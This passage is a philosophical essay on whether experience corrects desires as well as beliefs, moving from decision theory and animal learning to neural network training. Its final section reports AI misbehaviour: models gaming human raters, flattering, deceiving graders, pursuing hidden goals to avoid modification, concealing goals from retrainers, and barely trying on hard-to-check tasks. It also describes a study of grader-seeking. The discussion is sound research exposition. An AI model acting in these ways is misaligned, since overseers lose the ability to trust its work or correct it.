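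Hájek and Pettit suggest that what "good" refers to could depend on the speaker's mental state. Lewis assumed that G is the same proposition for everyone, whatever they believe. If G can be a different proposition for Maria after she gets the news, her credence in the new one may equal her new desire. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because for any value between 0 and 1 some proposition will have a matching credence. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply can be easy and still succeed, and that several established ethical theories do make goodness depend partly on the agent's mental state. This seems right as an answer to Lewis's proof. It is weaker support for the claim that evidence corrects desires, since evidence has not corrected a desire if the belief matches it only because the belief is now about a different proposition.

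Another proposal was to change the decision theory. Jeffrey's theory is *evidential*, meaning it evaluates an act by what the act would be evidence for, whereas *causal* decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* argues that an anti-Humean can escape Lewis's result by adopting a version of the causal theory, or by saying that the result applies only to extremely idealised agents. Williams (2010) replies in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that versions of Lewis's argument still work in most formulations of causal decision theory. Williams adds that the one formulation in which they can't be stated is open to objection on other grounds.

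Lewis's result therefore rules out only the simple equation V(A) = P(G), and only for an agent who satisfies invariance and can learn any kind of proposition. It doesn't show that basic desires are immune to evidence, but anyone who says they aren't still has to explain which facts are evidence about what is good.

### Two descriptions of the same preferences

So far we have taken for granted that we know which of an agent's states are credences and which are utilities. Decision theorists usually start from preferences, and then prove that an agent whose preferences are orderly enough behaves as if it had certain credences and utilities. In the framework due to Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, the preferences do not determine a unique pair. If P and V fit an agent's preferences, so do

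P′(A) = P(A)(cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b)/(cV(A) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be greater than 0, or the order of preference would change. Second, cV(A) + d must be greater than 0 for every possible proposition A, so that no possibility has a zero or negative probability. Third, cV(T) + d must equal 1, where T is something certain, such as that it will either rain or not. This gives T a probability of 1.

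*Bayesian Utility*, a short online essay, helps show why this works. It replaces utility with the product Q(A) = P(A)V(A), which it calls "shouldness". If two propositions can't both be true, the Q of their disjunction is the sum of their Qs, just as with probabilities. The value of A is then Q(A)/P(A). The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation mixes P and Q into P′ = cQ + dP and Q′ = aQ + bP. Since P and Q both add in this way, the mixtures do too. The essay concludes that there is nothing "inherently 'epistemic' about P".

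Suppose Ana has credence 0.5 in dry weather and 0.5 in rain, and assigns them values of 1 and −1, so the value of T is 0. If a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, all three conditions hold, and the formulas give a credence of 0.75 in dry weather and 0.25 in rain, with values of 0.667 and −2. On the first description, Ana thinks the weather could go either way and cares equally about both possibilities. On the second, she is fairly confident that it will stay dry but would hate it to rain. Her preferences are the same on both descriptions, since she still prefers dry weather to knowing nothing, and knowing nothing to rain.

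Evidence might show which description is right, since credences are supposed to respond to evidence and utilities are not. To test this, we can divide each kind of weather into cases where Ana goes hiking and cases where she stays at home, keeping the averages the same.

| Outcome | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking, dry | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.4375 | 0.857 |
| At home, dry | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
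| Hiking, rain | 0.25 | −1.5 | 0.0625 | −6 |
| At home, rain | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.667 |

Hiking and staying at home both have an expected value of 0 on either description, so Ana is indifferent. Then she gets a radar warning that is nine times as probable before rain as before dry weather, which multiplies her odds of rain by nine on each description. Her credence in rain goes from 0.5 to 0.9 on the first description and from 0.25 to 0.75 on the second. Hiking now has an expected value of −1.2 on the first and −3 on the second, while staying at home has −0.4 and −0.5, so she stays at home on both.

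In both descriptions, the evidence changes the credences but not the values of the four outcomes, so we can't use this asymmetry between belief and desire to decide which description is correct. The same is true for any evidence E. After learning E, an agent ranks her options by the value of each one together with E, and because V′ always rises when V does, both descriptions give the same ranking.

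The second description is peculiar because it makes rain less probable if Ana goes hiking (0.125) than if she stays at home (0.375), as if her hiking were evidence of good weather. On the first description, rain is equally probable either way. Ana could fairly object that she doesn't believe her hiking is evidence of good weather, but she would then be reporting her beliefs, which goes beyond her preferences about weather and hiking.

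London and Mohseni mention three assumptions that would make the credences unique. One is that utilities are unbounded. If Ana's values had neither an upper nor a lower limit, cV + d would be negative for some outcome unless c were 0, which would make P′ the same as P. But it is hard to believe that we can know what people think about the weather only if their likes and dislikes are unlimited. The other two assumptions add judgments about which propositions are more probable, or equally probable, to preferences. These are more realistic, but they include information about belief from the start.

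The same problem arises in Leonard Savage's theory (1954), the most common in economics. It seems to yield unique credences, but Karni points out that it does so by the convention that a given prize has the same utility in every state of the world. An ice cream may well be worth less in the rain. If we allow for this, we can double the odds of rain, halve the utility of everything that happens in it, and predict all the same choices. As Karni says, infinitely many sets of credences fit those choices.

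Karni separates a person's beliefs from her tastes by considering a wider range of choices. The person chooses a plan that specifies what to do and what to bet for each signal she might receive, such as which diet to follow and which insurance to buy for each possible result of a cholesterol test. Under Karni's axioms, her choices among these plans determine a single set of credences. One axiom is that the test result doesn't affect how strongly she prefers one payment to another in a given state of health. The method therefore depends on the assumption that signals don't change her tastes, and it can't be used to test that assumption.

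Getting the division between credences and utilities wrong can matter in practice. Karni cites work on insurance for people who can affect their own risks. An insurer may attribute the wrong credences and utilities to a customer that still fit her current choices, and then mispredict what she will choose after new information arrives. It may offer her a policy that she is willing to buy but that gives her too little reason to take precautions.

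All of these results concern agents whose preferences are consistent. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann consider an observer who sees everything an agent does but doesn't know how well it chooses. They describe behaviour as the result of the agent's preferences and a planner, the procedure that turns those preferences into actions. Many pairs of preferences and planners produce the same behaviour. The agent might be perfectly rational and want exactly what it does, be perfectly irrational and want the reverse, or have no preferences and simply behave that way.

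Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these absurd pairs, which are about as simple as the simplest explanation available. More observation doesn't rule them out either, because the pairs all predict the same behavior in every situation. If Sam walks out into heavy rain without his umbrella, he may have believed that it would stay dry, he may like getting wet, or he may have forgotten the umbrella. If he then swears, most people would conclude that he doesn't like getting wet, but only because they assume that people swear at things they dislike.

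## How experience changes what people and animals want

Decision theorists assume that evidence does not change basic desires, but experiments can partly settle whether this is true of living creatures. The exclusive claim, that the world corrects only beliefs, would be false if experience could show a desire to be wrong without first showing some belief to be false. Rats are well suited to the search for such a case because researchers can control what they have eaten and how hungry they were when they ate it.

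### Rats that have to eat the food first

In the early 1990s, the psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson studied what happens when an animal's needs change after it has learned to work for a food. *Animal emotion*, a review article, describes an experiment that Balleine published in 1992. Rats with plenty to eat learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food, either high-protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution. Balleine then deprived some of the rats of food and let all of them press the lever again. This time the lever delivered nothing, so the rats could not taste the food and learn how much they now valued it.

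The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. Another group had eaten one of the new foods while hungry before the test, and these rats adjusted their pressing to the food's higher value. Hunger made rats work harder for the pellets only if they had already eaten them while hungry.

The same thing happens in reverse, and with thirst. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports that rats trained to press a lever while hungry do not press less when they are no longer hungry until they have eaten the food in that state. In another experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for a sugar solution. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, they did more of whatever had earned the solution, but only if they had first drunk it while thirsty. Learned reactions to a signal for food, however, follow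 changes in hunger directly. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* found the same kind of learning from experience, which psychologists call *incentive learning*, in mice that drank sugar solution after their level of hunger had changed.

Some rats press harder in the test because they have already had the food while hungry. A mismatch between desire and world does not explain the difference, because every rat presses and gets nothing, so the desire for food goes unfulfilled in all of them. A rat loses the belief that there is food in its bowl when it finds the bowl empty, but its desire for the pellets grew stronger when it got them.

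Someone who accepts the exclusive claim can say that the rat has only learned a fact, that these pellets are good when one is hungry. *On the origin of the reward function* describes the finding similarly, as learning that helps an animal to know when an outcome is desirable. On this reading, the rat wants the pellets because it wants to feel better, and its desire to feel better has not changed. The rat didn't have to learn to find food pleasant when hungry, since evolution supplied that response, much as an engineer chooses the reward for a learning machine. On the other reading, the rat has no belief about whether the pellets are good, and eating them just changed how much it wants them. Both readings predict the same lever-pressing, so the experiments can't show which is right.

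### A traveller who learns what to drink

The American philosopher Peter Railton (1986) gives a human case of the same kind in *Moral Realism*. Lonnie is miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk will make him worse. To say what would be good for Lonnie, Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about himself and his situation and reasons without error. We ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want himself to want if he were back in Lonnie's position, and he would choose clear fluids. Railton concludes that Lonnie has an "objective interest" in clear fluids, which depends on facts about his body and circumstances and not on what he currently wants.

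Lonnie drinks the milk and feels much worse. Then he notices a sign for 7-Up, a drink he knows from home, and buys several bottles. The next morning he feels much better. On later trips he gets ill again, drinks clearish liquids and recovers, until he wants such drinks when he is ill and is averse to milk. He may know nothing about dehydration and may even be superstitious about 7-Up.

Railton calls this process the *wants/interests mechanism*. Through trial and error, people tend to keep the wants that lead to satisfactory results. He argues that something like it must exist, because humans who couldn't bring their wants roughly into line with their needs would have died out. He also thinks it is unreliable, because people often never discover some of their most fundamental interests, and a culture can teach its members to want things that are bad for them. Railton offers this as a plausible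 story without experimental support, but the evidence from rats makes it more credible, since they also learn what to want by consuming things and feeling the results.

Lonnie's desire for milk harmed him when he fulfilled it. If the problem had been a mismatch between his desire and the world, drinking the milk would have fixed it. A false belief is different, because it would stop being false if the world changed to match it.

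Hume could easily have replied that Lonnie wanted to settle his stomach and chose the wrong drink. Lonnie's desire for milk looks derived, like a man's longing for a fruit that ends when he learns how it tastes. Railton needs a case in which experience corrects a desire for something wanted for its own sake.

### Disappointment as a kind of evidence

Railton gives the example of a young lawyer in his chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (2017), edited by Lauria and Julien Deonna. She has long wanted to become a partner in a leading firm, but stops wanting it as she learns what that life is like. Defenders of the usual view say that she wanted a satisfying life all along and had a false belief about how to get one. Railton replies that desire has its own way of learning, similar to that of belief.

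On Railton's account, a desire includes a feeling of attraction towards something, which produces both an expectation that it will be satisfying and an effort to get it. The attraction weakens if the thing turns out worse than expected and grows if it turns out better. A belief likewise involves a degree of confidence, which produces expectations and grows or shrinks as they are met or disappointed. He concludes that desire has both directions of fit, because the attraction can be out of proportion to the value of what a person wants, and the effort is directed at changing the world.

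*Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), a short online essay about an earlier paper of Railton's, objects that this looks like a description of derived desires only. Someone who wants to try an exotic fruit because he expects a novel and pleasant taste seems to want the taste, and the fruit is only a means to it. One way to meet this serious difficulty is to ask whether the person would accept a substitute. If the lawyer would have swapped the partnership for any equally satisfying career, the partnership was a means. If she would have refused because she wanted to be a partner, then her expectation of satisfaction supported the desire but was not its object. People do have desires of this second kind, and disappointment can weaken them too.

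Railton also quotes Hume against the view usually called Humean. Hume complained that people "desire objects more according to their situation than their intrinsic value", meaning that they prefer what is near to what is better but further away. He wrote that they do this even when fully convinced that the distant thing is better. In that case the belief is right, so the fault must lie in the desire. A strict Humean could answer that the fault is only a conflict among the person's desires, since she also wants the distant thing and would choose it when calmer. That answer covers most cases of impatience, but it is harder to reconcile with Hume's phrase "intrinsic value".

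The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has found evidence that the two parts of desire in Railton's account are separate. Berridge distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure something gives, from *wanting*, the pull that makes an animal go after it. Dogs whose stomachs experimenters kept full through a tube still strongly wanted to eat when they saw food, contrary to an older theory that animals eat to reduce the discomfort of hunger. Railton takes this as evidence that the dogs have a favourable representation of eating, which makes them want to eat even when they don't need food.

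People normally like what they want, but some people with an addiction go on craving a drug that no longer gives them euphoria. If Railton is right, each joyless dose ought to weaken the craving, so a craving that persists is a failure of learning. Such a craving resembles a delusion that resists all evidence. Felt results therefore do not always correct a desire, and we can find fault with a desire that they have failed to correct. The fault is again not a mismatch between the desire and the world, since the addict often gets exactly what she craves.

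### Wanting less because there is less to have

Lonnie, the lawyer and the addict all change or keep a desire after getting something they wanted. People also lose desires when they don't get what they want, as the fox did with the grapes. The political theorist Jon Elster, who named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable, calls the resulting desires *adaptive preferences*. He means the desires of people who adjust their wants to what is available without noticing, not of those who deliberately give up a hopeless ambition.

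Law objects to Smith's definition of desire with a case from the economist Amartya Sen. Sen reported that Indian women typically rated their own health higher than the men rated theirs, although by outside measures the women were no healthier. He suggests that the women were content with relatively poor health because they knew that care was harder for them to get. According to Law, their desire for good health care disappears when they see that they will not receive it. If so, a desire has disappeared in response to a mismatch with the world, but by Smith's definition desires do not tend to do this.

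The evidence for this is indirect. A woman who says her health is good is reporting a belief, and she might hold that belief and still want a doctor. She might also have learned that saying what she wants is no use. But the explanation is plausible, since people often stop wanting things they have never had a chance of getting.

If the women did stop wanting care, their desire changed but was not corrected. The shortage was evidence that they would not get care, but not that care would do them no good. If a clinic opened in the village, a woman who had stopped wanting care would still benefit from it, so her old desire was the better one. Lonnie's new desire, by contrast, is better than his old one, because clear fluids help him.

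Adapting is not always a fault, though. A man of sixty who still longs to play professional football might be happier if he stopped. His good reason to give up the desire would be that it makes him miserable, and someone who enjoyed a hopeless longing might have no such reason. A false belief is mistaken however it makes the person feel.

Law argues that a mental state can be judged by two kinds of standard. Suppose someone offers you a vast sum of money to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall. If you come to believe it, the money gives you a practical reason to keep the belief, and the evidence gives you a reason to give it up. Law thinks that only practical and moral reasons bear directly on desires. We have to know what a desire is a desire for before we can say whether it ought to persist. Law concludes that one state could have both directions of fit, since the standard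 by which a person should change a state can differ from the standard by which she should keep it.

### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Gregory's view goes further by making the standard for desires a kind of truth. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, he proposes that to desire to do something just is to believe that you have a reason to do it, meaning something that counts in favour of doing it. On this view, if Ann wants to read Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, she believes that something counts in favour of reading it, perhaps that it will be fun. The reason need not be moral or strong.

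This would explain why people respond to evidence when they decide what they want. If a friend offers you a spare plane ticket to China, you decide whether you want to go by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather. Gregory describes seeing a trailer that made *The King's Speech* look very dull, but wanting to see the film anyway because friends and reviewers had told him it was excellent. He uses the example against a rival view on which desires are *appearances* of the good, since testimony often changes what we want but rarely changes how things look.

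Gregory answers the worry that desires would have the wrong direction of fit if they were beliefs by arguing that the state has two contents. Ann's desire to read *Foundation* represents it as true that she has a reason to read the book, and it represents her reading the book as something to bring about. Her desire is mistaken if the book has nothing to offer her, but not merely because she hasn't read it yet. Defenders of besires, states that are both beliefs and desires, gave the same answer about moral beliefs.

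The view faces objections from cases in which desires and beliefs about reasons seem to come apart.

Hunger comes over us whatever we think, and unlike a belief, it feels like something. Gregory separates this feeling from the desire to eat. People often want dessert when they are not hungry, and someone on a religious fast may be hungry without wanting to eat. Balleine's experiment supports this distinction, because the rats were hungrier without wanting the pellets more. Though not a belief, the feeling usually gives us a reason to eat, and we usually recognize that reason.

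The rat experiments are also a problem for Gregory's view, because rats do not seem to have beliefs about reasons. He suggests that we can either credit animals with a very simple grasp of reasons, as he is willing to do for chimpanzees, or say that they have only *drives*, which are more primitive than desires, as he is willing to say of salmon. Rats fit neither option well. If a drive simply pushed them to eat, being hungrier should have made them press the lever more, and it seems extravagant to credit them with the thought that something counts in favour of pressing it.

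**Weakness of will.** Sally knows that she has very good reasons to stop smoking, but she goes on smoking. According to the objection, she has the belief but lacks the desire. Gregory replies that she does want to quit, which is why she is frustrated, but her desire fails to move her. Desires can motivate people without always doing so, just as beer can make people drunk but doesn't always. In *Are All Normative Judgments Desire-Like?*, Gregory (2017) defends this distinction between having a power and using it. He also limits the view to beliefs about one's own reasons, since a woman may judge that a stranger ought to save his own mother instead of hers without wanting him to.

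Amy, a heroin addict, craves the drug although she believes she has very little reason to take it. Gregory gives three possible explanations. She may have a weak desire that motivates her far more than it should, a compulsive drive that is not a desire at all, or some mixture of these with a real desire to avoid withdrawal. Berridge's work gives the second explanation some support, since it suggests that the pull of a drug can outlast the pleasure. But if we call every urge that doesn't respond to reasons a drive, no urge could ever count against Gregory's theory, so he needs some independent way of telling drives from desires.

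The philosopher Timothy Schroeder raises a further objection, summarized in the introduction to Lauria and Deonna's collection. He argues that the brain structures most relevant to motivation are distinct from those involved in perception, memory and belief. Schroeder was arguing against a similar theory of T. M. Scanlon's, but his evidence is also a problem for anyone who says that a desire is simply a belief. It is less of a problem for Railton, because he holds that the part of a desire that evaluates its object is a feeling.

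Lauria agrees that desires can be incorrect but denies that they are beliefs. He proposes that to desire something is to represent it as what *ought to be*. Sam represents a sunny London as how things should be, although nobody has a duty to make it sunny. The "ought" is part of how Sam represents the sunshine, so he need not have any belief about what ought to be the case. If someone breaks a promise, the rule that he should have kept it isn't at fault, and Lauria thinks desires have their direction of fit because they resemble such rules. His theory covers wishes about the weather more easily than Gregory's, which defines only desires to *do* something. But it sounds too solemn for whims. Lauria mentions once wanting a paper plane because he finds them beautiful, and it is odd to think that he represented his having one as how the world should be.

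### What counts against a desire

In all these cases, anyone who criticizes a desire relies on something besides the fact that its object is missing. Comparing cases in which people get what they want with cases in which they don't makes this clearer:

| State | Does its content hold? | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lonnie's desire to drink milk | Yes, once he drinks it | It makes him more ill |
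| An addict's craving for another dose | Yes, once she takes it | She no longer enjoys the drug, and it harms her |
| A woman's desire for health care that she can't get | No | Nothing |
| Sam's belief that it is sunny in London, when it is raining | No | It is false |

The normative claim that a mismatch with the world counts against beliefs but not desires therefore still holds. Even if Gregory is right, a desire is false only when there is no reason to pursue what the person wants, and that can be the case whether or not they get it.

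The claim that the world corrects only beliefs is harder to defend. Adaptive preferences don't refute it, because the world changes those desires without showing anything wrong with them. Addiction doesn't refute it either, because there the world fails to change a desire that is bad for the person who has it. The rats and Lonnie are weak evidence against the claim, since we can always suppose that they want food or drink as a means to feeling better. The lawyer is stronger evidence. If she wanted the partnership for its own sake, her disappointment gave her a reason to stop wanting it, even if she had never had a false belief about what being a partner would be like.

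On Gregory's theory, the claim that the world corrects only beliefs is true, but only because the theory counts desires as beliefs. The world would then correct Ann's desire to read *Foundation* just as it corrects Sam's opinion about the weather, and the claim would not help distinguish beliefs from desires.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the standards for desires depend on desires. In most of Gregory's examples of evidence bearing on desires, a person already cares about something, such as enjoying a film, and learns how to get it. A Humean can accept all of them. It is less clear what evidence could show someone that enjoyment was no reason to do anything.

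Railton's standard has a similar limit. Lonnie-Plus knows everything relevant, but he still has to consult what he would want Lonnie to want. Railton accepts that some people might need unappealing things to flourish, and he does not think full information would have to change this. Two fully informed people could therefore want different things for themselves without either being mistaken. Experience can correct Lonnie's choice of drink because he already feels better when he is well and worse when he is ill. If he felt the same after milk as after 7-Up, more trips abroad would not teach him which to want.

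## What corrects a neural network during and after training

Lonnie could learn what to drink when he was ill because some drinks already made him feel better than others. A neural network has no such starting point, so its developers have to supply a standard. The network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*, which determine how it turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output. Developers choose a formula for the *loss*, which measures how bad each output is. A procedure called *gradient descent* then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight in that direction.

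This procedure treats a weight that helps describe the world the same way as one that helps set a goal. For example, a heater controller might have only two weights: a correction, b, and a target, t. The controller adds b to the sensor's reading, x, to estimate the room's temperature. The heater's output is the target minus the estimate, t − (x + b). The sensor is accurate, so b should be 0, and the people in the room want 20 degrees, so t should be 20.

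The controller starts with b at 0 and t at 18. In a room at 15 degrees its output is 3, but the engineer's training example gives 5 as the right answer. If the loss is half the squared error, it is 2. Its slope is −2 with respect to t and 2 with respect to b. With a step size of 0.5, each weight moves by half its slope in the direction that lowers the loss, so t rises to 19 and b falls to −1. The output is now 19 − 14, or 5, so the loss is zero.

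Only the target was wrong, but training changed both weights. The controller's target and estimate are now both 1 degree too low. These errors cancel at every temperature, so more examples of this kind won't correct either one. The engineer could fix this by adding a second term to the loss, for the difference between the controller's estimate and a good thermometer's reading. That would bring b back to 0, and t would then rise to 20. Real networks have billions of weights, and nobody can label most of them as part of a description or part of a goal. Training can change any weight that affects the outputs the loss measures, but the loss doesn't show which weights are wrong.

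### A learned value that describes and steers

In *reinforcement learning*, developers don't supply the right outputs. The system tries actions and receives a reward, a score for how good the result was. Many such systems store a *Q-value* for each action, which is an estimate of the reward it will bring. After each try, the system updates the estimate:

new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward and α is the step size. When an action affects what the system can do next, the estimate also includes later rewards, but the correction works the same way.

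For example, a program might control a simulated rat that can press a lever or do nothing. The program's estimate of the reward, called a Q-value, is 0 for doing nothing and 0.2 for pressing. The program picks the action with the higher value, so the rat presses and receives a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.5, the Q-value for pressing becomes 0.2 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.6. The designers then change the reward to −1. When the rat presses again, the Q-value becomes 0.6 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.6), or −0.2, so the rat stops pressing.

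The Q-value changes when it doesn't match the reward, as a belief does, but it also determines what the rat does, as a desire would. It doesn't meet Smith's definition of a desire, because a desire must also persist through contrary perceptions. It is more like the conviction that kept the marathon runner going until she broke her ankle. A Humean could call it a derived desire, since the rat presses only because of an estimate of what pressing will bring.

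Nothing in the calculation changes the reward. If the designers had typed −1 instead of 1 by mistake, the rat would learn to avoid the lever, and pressing it more often would not reveal the error. The reward therefore plays the same role as the thermostat's set point, but it is usually not a state of the agent. It comes from a separate program that the designers run during training, and if they switch that program off, the rat keeps acting on its last estimates.

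Even during training, the world can correct the estimate only if the rat presses the lever. If the designers changed the reward back to 1, a program that always chose the action with the higher estimated value would never press the lever again, and its estimate would stay at −0.2. Designers therefore usually make such programs try a random action occasionally.

### Whether reality corrects goals

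Some people who think that advanced AI could be catastrophic rest part of their case on this asymmetry. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version in a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he wrote, and training then repairs whatever produced them. He argued that training doesn't correct a wrong goal in this way as long as the system does well on the cases its developers test. He concluded that a system's *capabilities*, such as its ability to predict and plan, will extend further to new situations than its *alignment*, the match between its goals and the ones its developers intended.

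His colleague Nate Soares compares capabilities to a well. Many kinds of training pull a system into it, because accurate thinking helps with nearly every task, but the well has a "free parameter", which is what the system is trying to achieve. Both men use human evolution as their example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants. Humans became able to land on the Moon, but they did not come to care about spreading their genes, and they now use contraception.

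Defenders of the claim that the world corrects only beliefs also apply it to machines. They add that good reasoning is connected across subjects in a way that good goals are not. A flaw that spoils a system's predictions in economics will probably spoil its predictions in biochemistry too, so training in either field tends to remove it. But a system could predict the movements of the stars without caring about human welfare, so training it to make those predictions need not correct its goals.

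OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives this some support. The researchers compared three models that had gone through an extra stage of training meant to affect their alignment, followed by the same training in reasoning. The models did not differ significantly on hard science questions or programming problems, so scores on those tests could not have corrected any differences in alignment. The alignment training influenced behaviour in situations similar to its data, but the influence weakened in less similar ones.

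Reality does not correct a network's beliefs directly either. The loss does, and developers choose it. A language model in its first stage of training learns to predict the next word of a text, and the loss corrects it when it gets the word wrong, whether or not the text is true. If most of the texts gave the wrong date for a battle, training would push the model towards the wrong date. If half of the training examples reward decent conduct, a preference for indecent conduct raises the loss as much as a false belief does. The feedback can also become more precise as the network improves. For example, a system that has learned never to lie will still lose points if it tells a murderer where his victim is hiding.

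Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, add that comparing training with evolution is misleading. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network. They think gradient descent is more like learning in a human brain. A child who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably come to condemn it too. They conclude that "you do get what you train for," contrary to what Yudkowsky and Soares had argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

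They seem to be right that training can change goals. In the heater, the loss changed the target as easily as the estimate. But Yudkowsky's list also contains reasons to doubt that developers can choose a loss that corrects goals accurately. People who rate a system's answers make predictable mistakes, so a system that learns from their ratings learns those mistakes too. It can also get a high rating by deceiving the raters.

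*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, explains why errors of this kind do more damage to goals than to abilities. The essay describes an engineer who means to train a model on weather records but uses the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake. The model will be poor at reciting weather records, but it will still know more than it did before. But if raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, training will produce a flatterer that is no closer to being sincere.

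A loss also cannot distinguish between two systems that behave alike for different reasons. Suppose developers want a system that makes diamonds. A system with that goal can have the same loss as one whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and which makes diamonds because it has worked out that its developers will modify it otherwise. Different beliefs can also produce the same loss, as the heater's cancelling errors showed, but a false belief about diamonds is likely to cause trouble in some other task. The goal of calculating pi can go unnoticed for as long as making diamonds is the best way to pursue it.

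### High scores and real help

Paul Christiano helped to invent *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people's ratings of a model's answers provide the reward. He discussed its weaknesses in November 2026, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned that this training gives a system an incentive to get a high score rather than to help people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano saying that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

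Christiano's worry is compatible with the slogan that you get what you train for. If graders reward whatever looks like help, developers are training the model to look helpful. Barnett and colleagues count flattery and the gaming of rewards among the most plausible risks. They expect developers to find and correct such faults in successive versions, as engineers did with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this won't work once a system is powerful enough to resist correction. Christiano's view is somewhere between these. According to the summary of his interview in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

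In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found some direct evidence that training can make a model follow its grader. They made two copies of an OpenAI model that was partway through reinforcement learning. They trained one copy on invented papers and news articles which implied that the grader preferred one way of writing code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. For the second copy, they swapped the preferences. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

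If the first copy uses that style 70 per cent of the time and the second uses it 30 per cent, the *grader gap* is 40 points. A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader, and a negative one means it tends to side with the leadership. The researchers repeated the test at several points in a training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, stayed fairly close to zero.

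They found a similar change in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then discovered that it needed the tool to finish its task. Late in training, whether it kept the promise depended far more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finished work. To check the method, the researchers also applied it to a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

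The invented documents changed what the model believed about the grader, and its behavior changed as a result. The experiment does not show whether pleasing the grader was a basic goal or a means to something else. Either way, such a goal is hard to remove by penalizing bad behavior because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, the penalty may change only the model's belief about what earns a reward. The model would then keep its promises until it came to believe that nobody was grading them. The heater failed in the same way because the loss changed its estimate when the fault was in its target.

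The experiment does not show how often released models behave like this, because developers give those models safety training. Its result does fit some complaints about them. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that models barely seem to try at tasks that are very hard to check, although its author suspects that this has partly separate causes. When nobody can tell good work from bad, the loss can't measure the difference.

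### Corrections that need no loss

When training ends, developers usually freeze the weights, and the loss has no further effect until they train the network again. But the network can still read new documents, act, and see what happens. Whether reality "hits back" at goals depends on whether the correction comes from the loss, new documents, or the results of the network's actions.

| What does the correcting | Does it reach beliefs? | Does it reach goals? | Whose standard applies? |
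|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Yes | Yes, if they affect the outputs it measures | The developers', as expressed in their data and graders |
| New evidence after training | Yes | Derived goals only | The facts, as far as the evidence reveals them |
| Success or failure in action | Yes | Derived goals, and basic goals only by the light of other goals | The system's own |

Those who say the loss can correct anything are right about training, but Yudkowsky and Soares have the better case about what happens afterwards, when new evidence changes only a system's derived goals, as the radar changed Sam's wish about his umbrella. If a system arranging someone's trip to Paris reads that the nine o'clock train isn't running, it will look for another, but it couldn't learn from any timetable that Paris was the wrong goal.

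Success and failure can correct a system without anybody's help. In another example from *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a quirk in the training data has taught a model that the answer to a logarithm problem almost always starts with 2. The model relies on this habit when it writes code to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, and the simulation goes wrong. It traces the error to the logarithm and recalculates it without the habit, and no developer has to know that the quirk existed.

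The essay contrasts this with a model whose training was supposed to teach it to be nice, but also taught it to make people dependent on it. The model might notice this tendency in its own behaviour. However, nothing comparable to the failed simulation shows that the tendency is a mistake, because it succeeds in making people dependent. The model can judge the tendency only by whatever else it values. It might drop the tendency, keep it, or decide to give up being nice instead.

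This explains why beliefs get so much more correction than goals do. Almost any goal gives a system reason to correct its beliefs, since a system that meant to exploit people would need accurate beliefs about them just as much as one that meant to help them. Only certain goals give it reason to correct its other goals. The essay allows that a model could have such a goal, which is to value what its trainers want it to value. All its other goals would then be derived from that one, and evidence about what the trainers want would correct them, as the taste of the fruit corrected the longing of Hume's imagined man. But developers would first have to train that goal into the model accurately enough for it to override the rest.

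People can correct a system's goal by objecting to what it does and retraining it. If they only object, the system learns that it is unwise to show the goal to people who might retrain it. That changes a belief, not the goal, and could make the goal harder to find.

The lawyer who stopped wanting a partnership suggests a limit to the argument. She got what she wanted and was disappointed, so she could judge an outcome by more than whether it matched her aim. A network under reinforcement learning has a rough equivalent, because a low reward can weaken a tendency even when the action achieved what the network was pursuing. Developers who continued training a system after its release would keep this source of correction, along with any faults in their graders. The strongest version of the claim that reality corrects only beliefs therefore applies to a system whose training has stopped, or one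 that has learned to evade training.

### How exact a goal has to be

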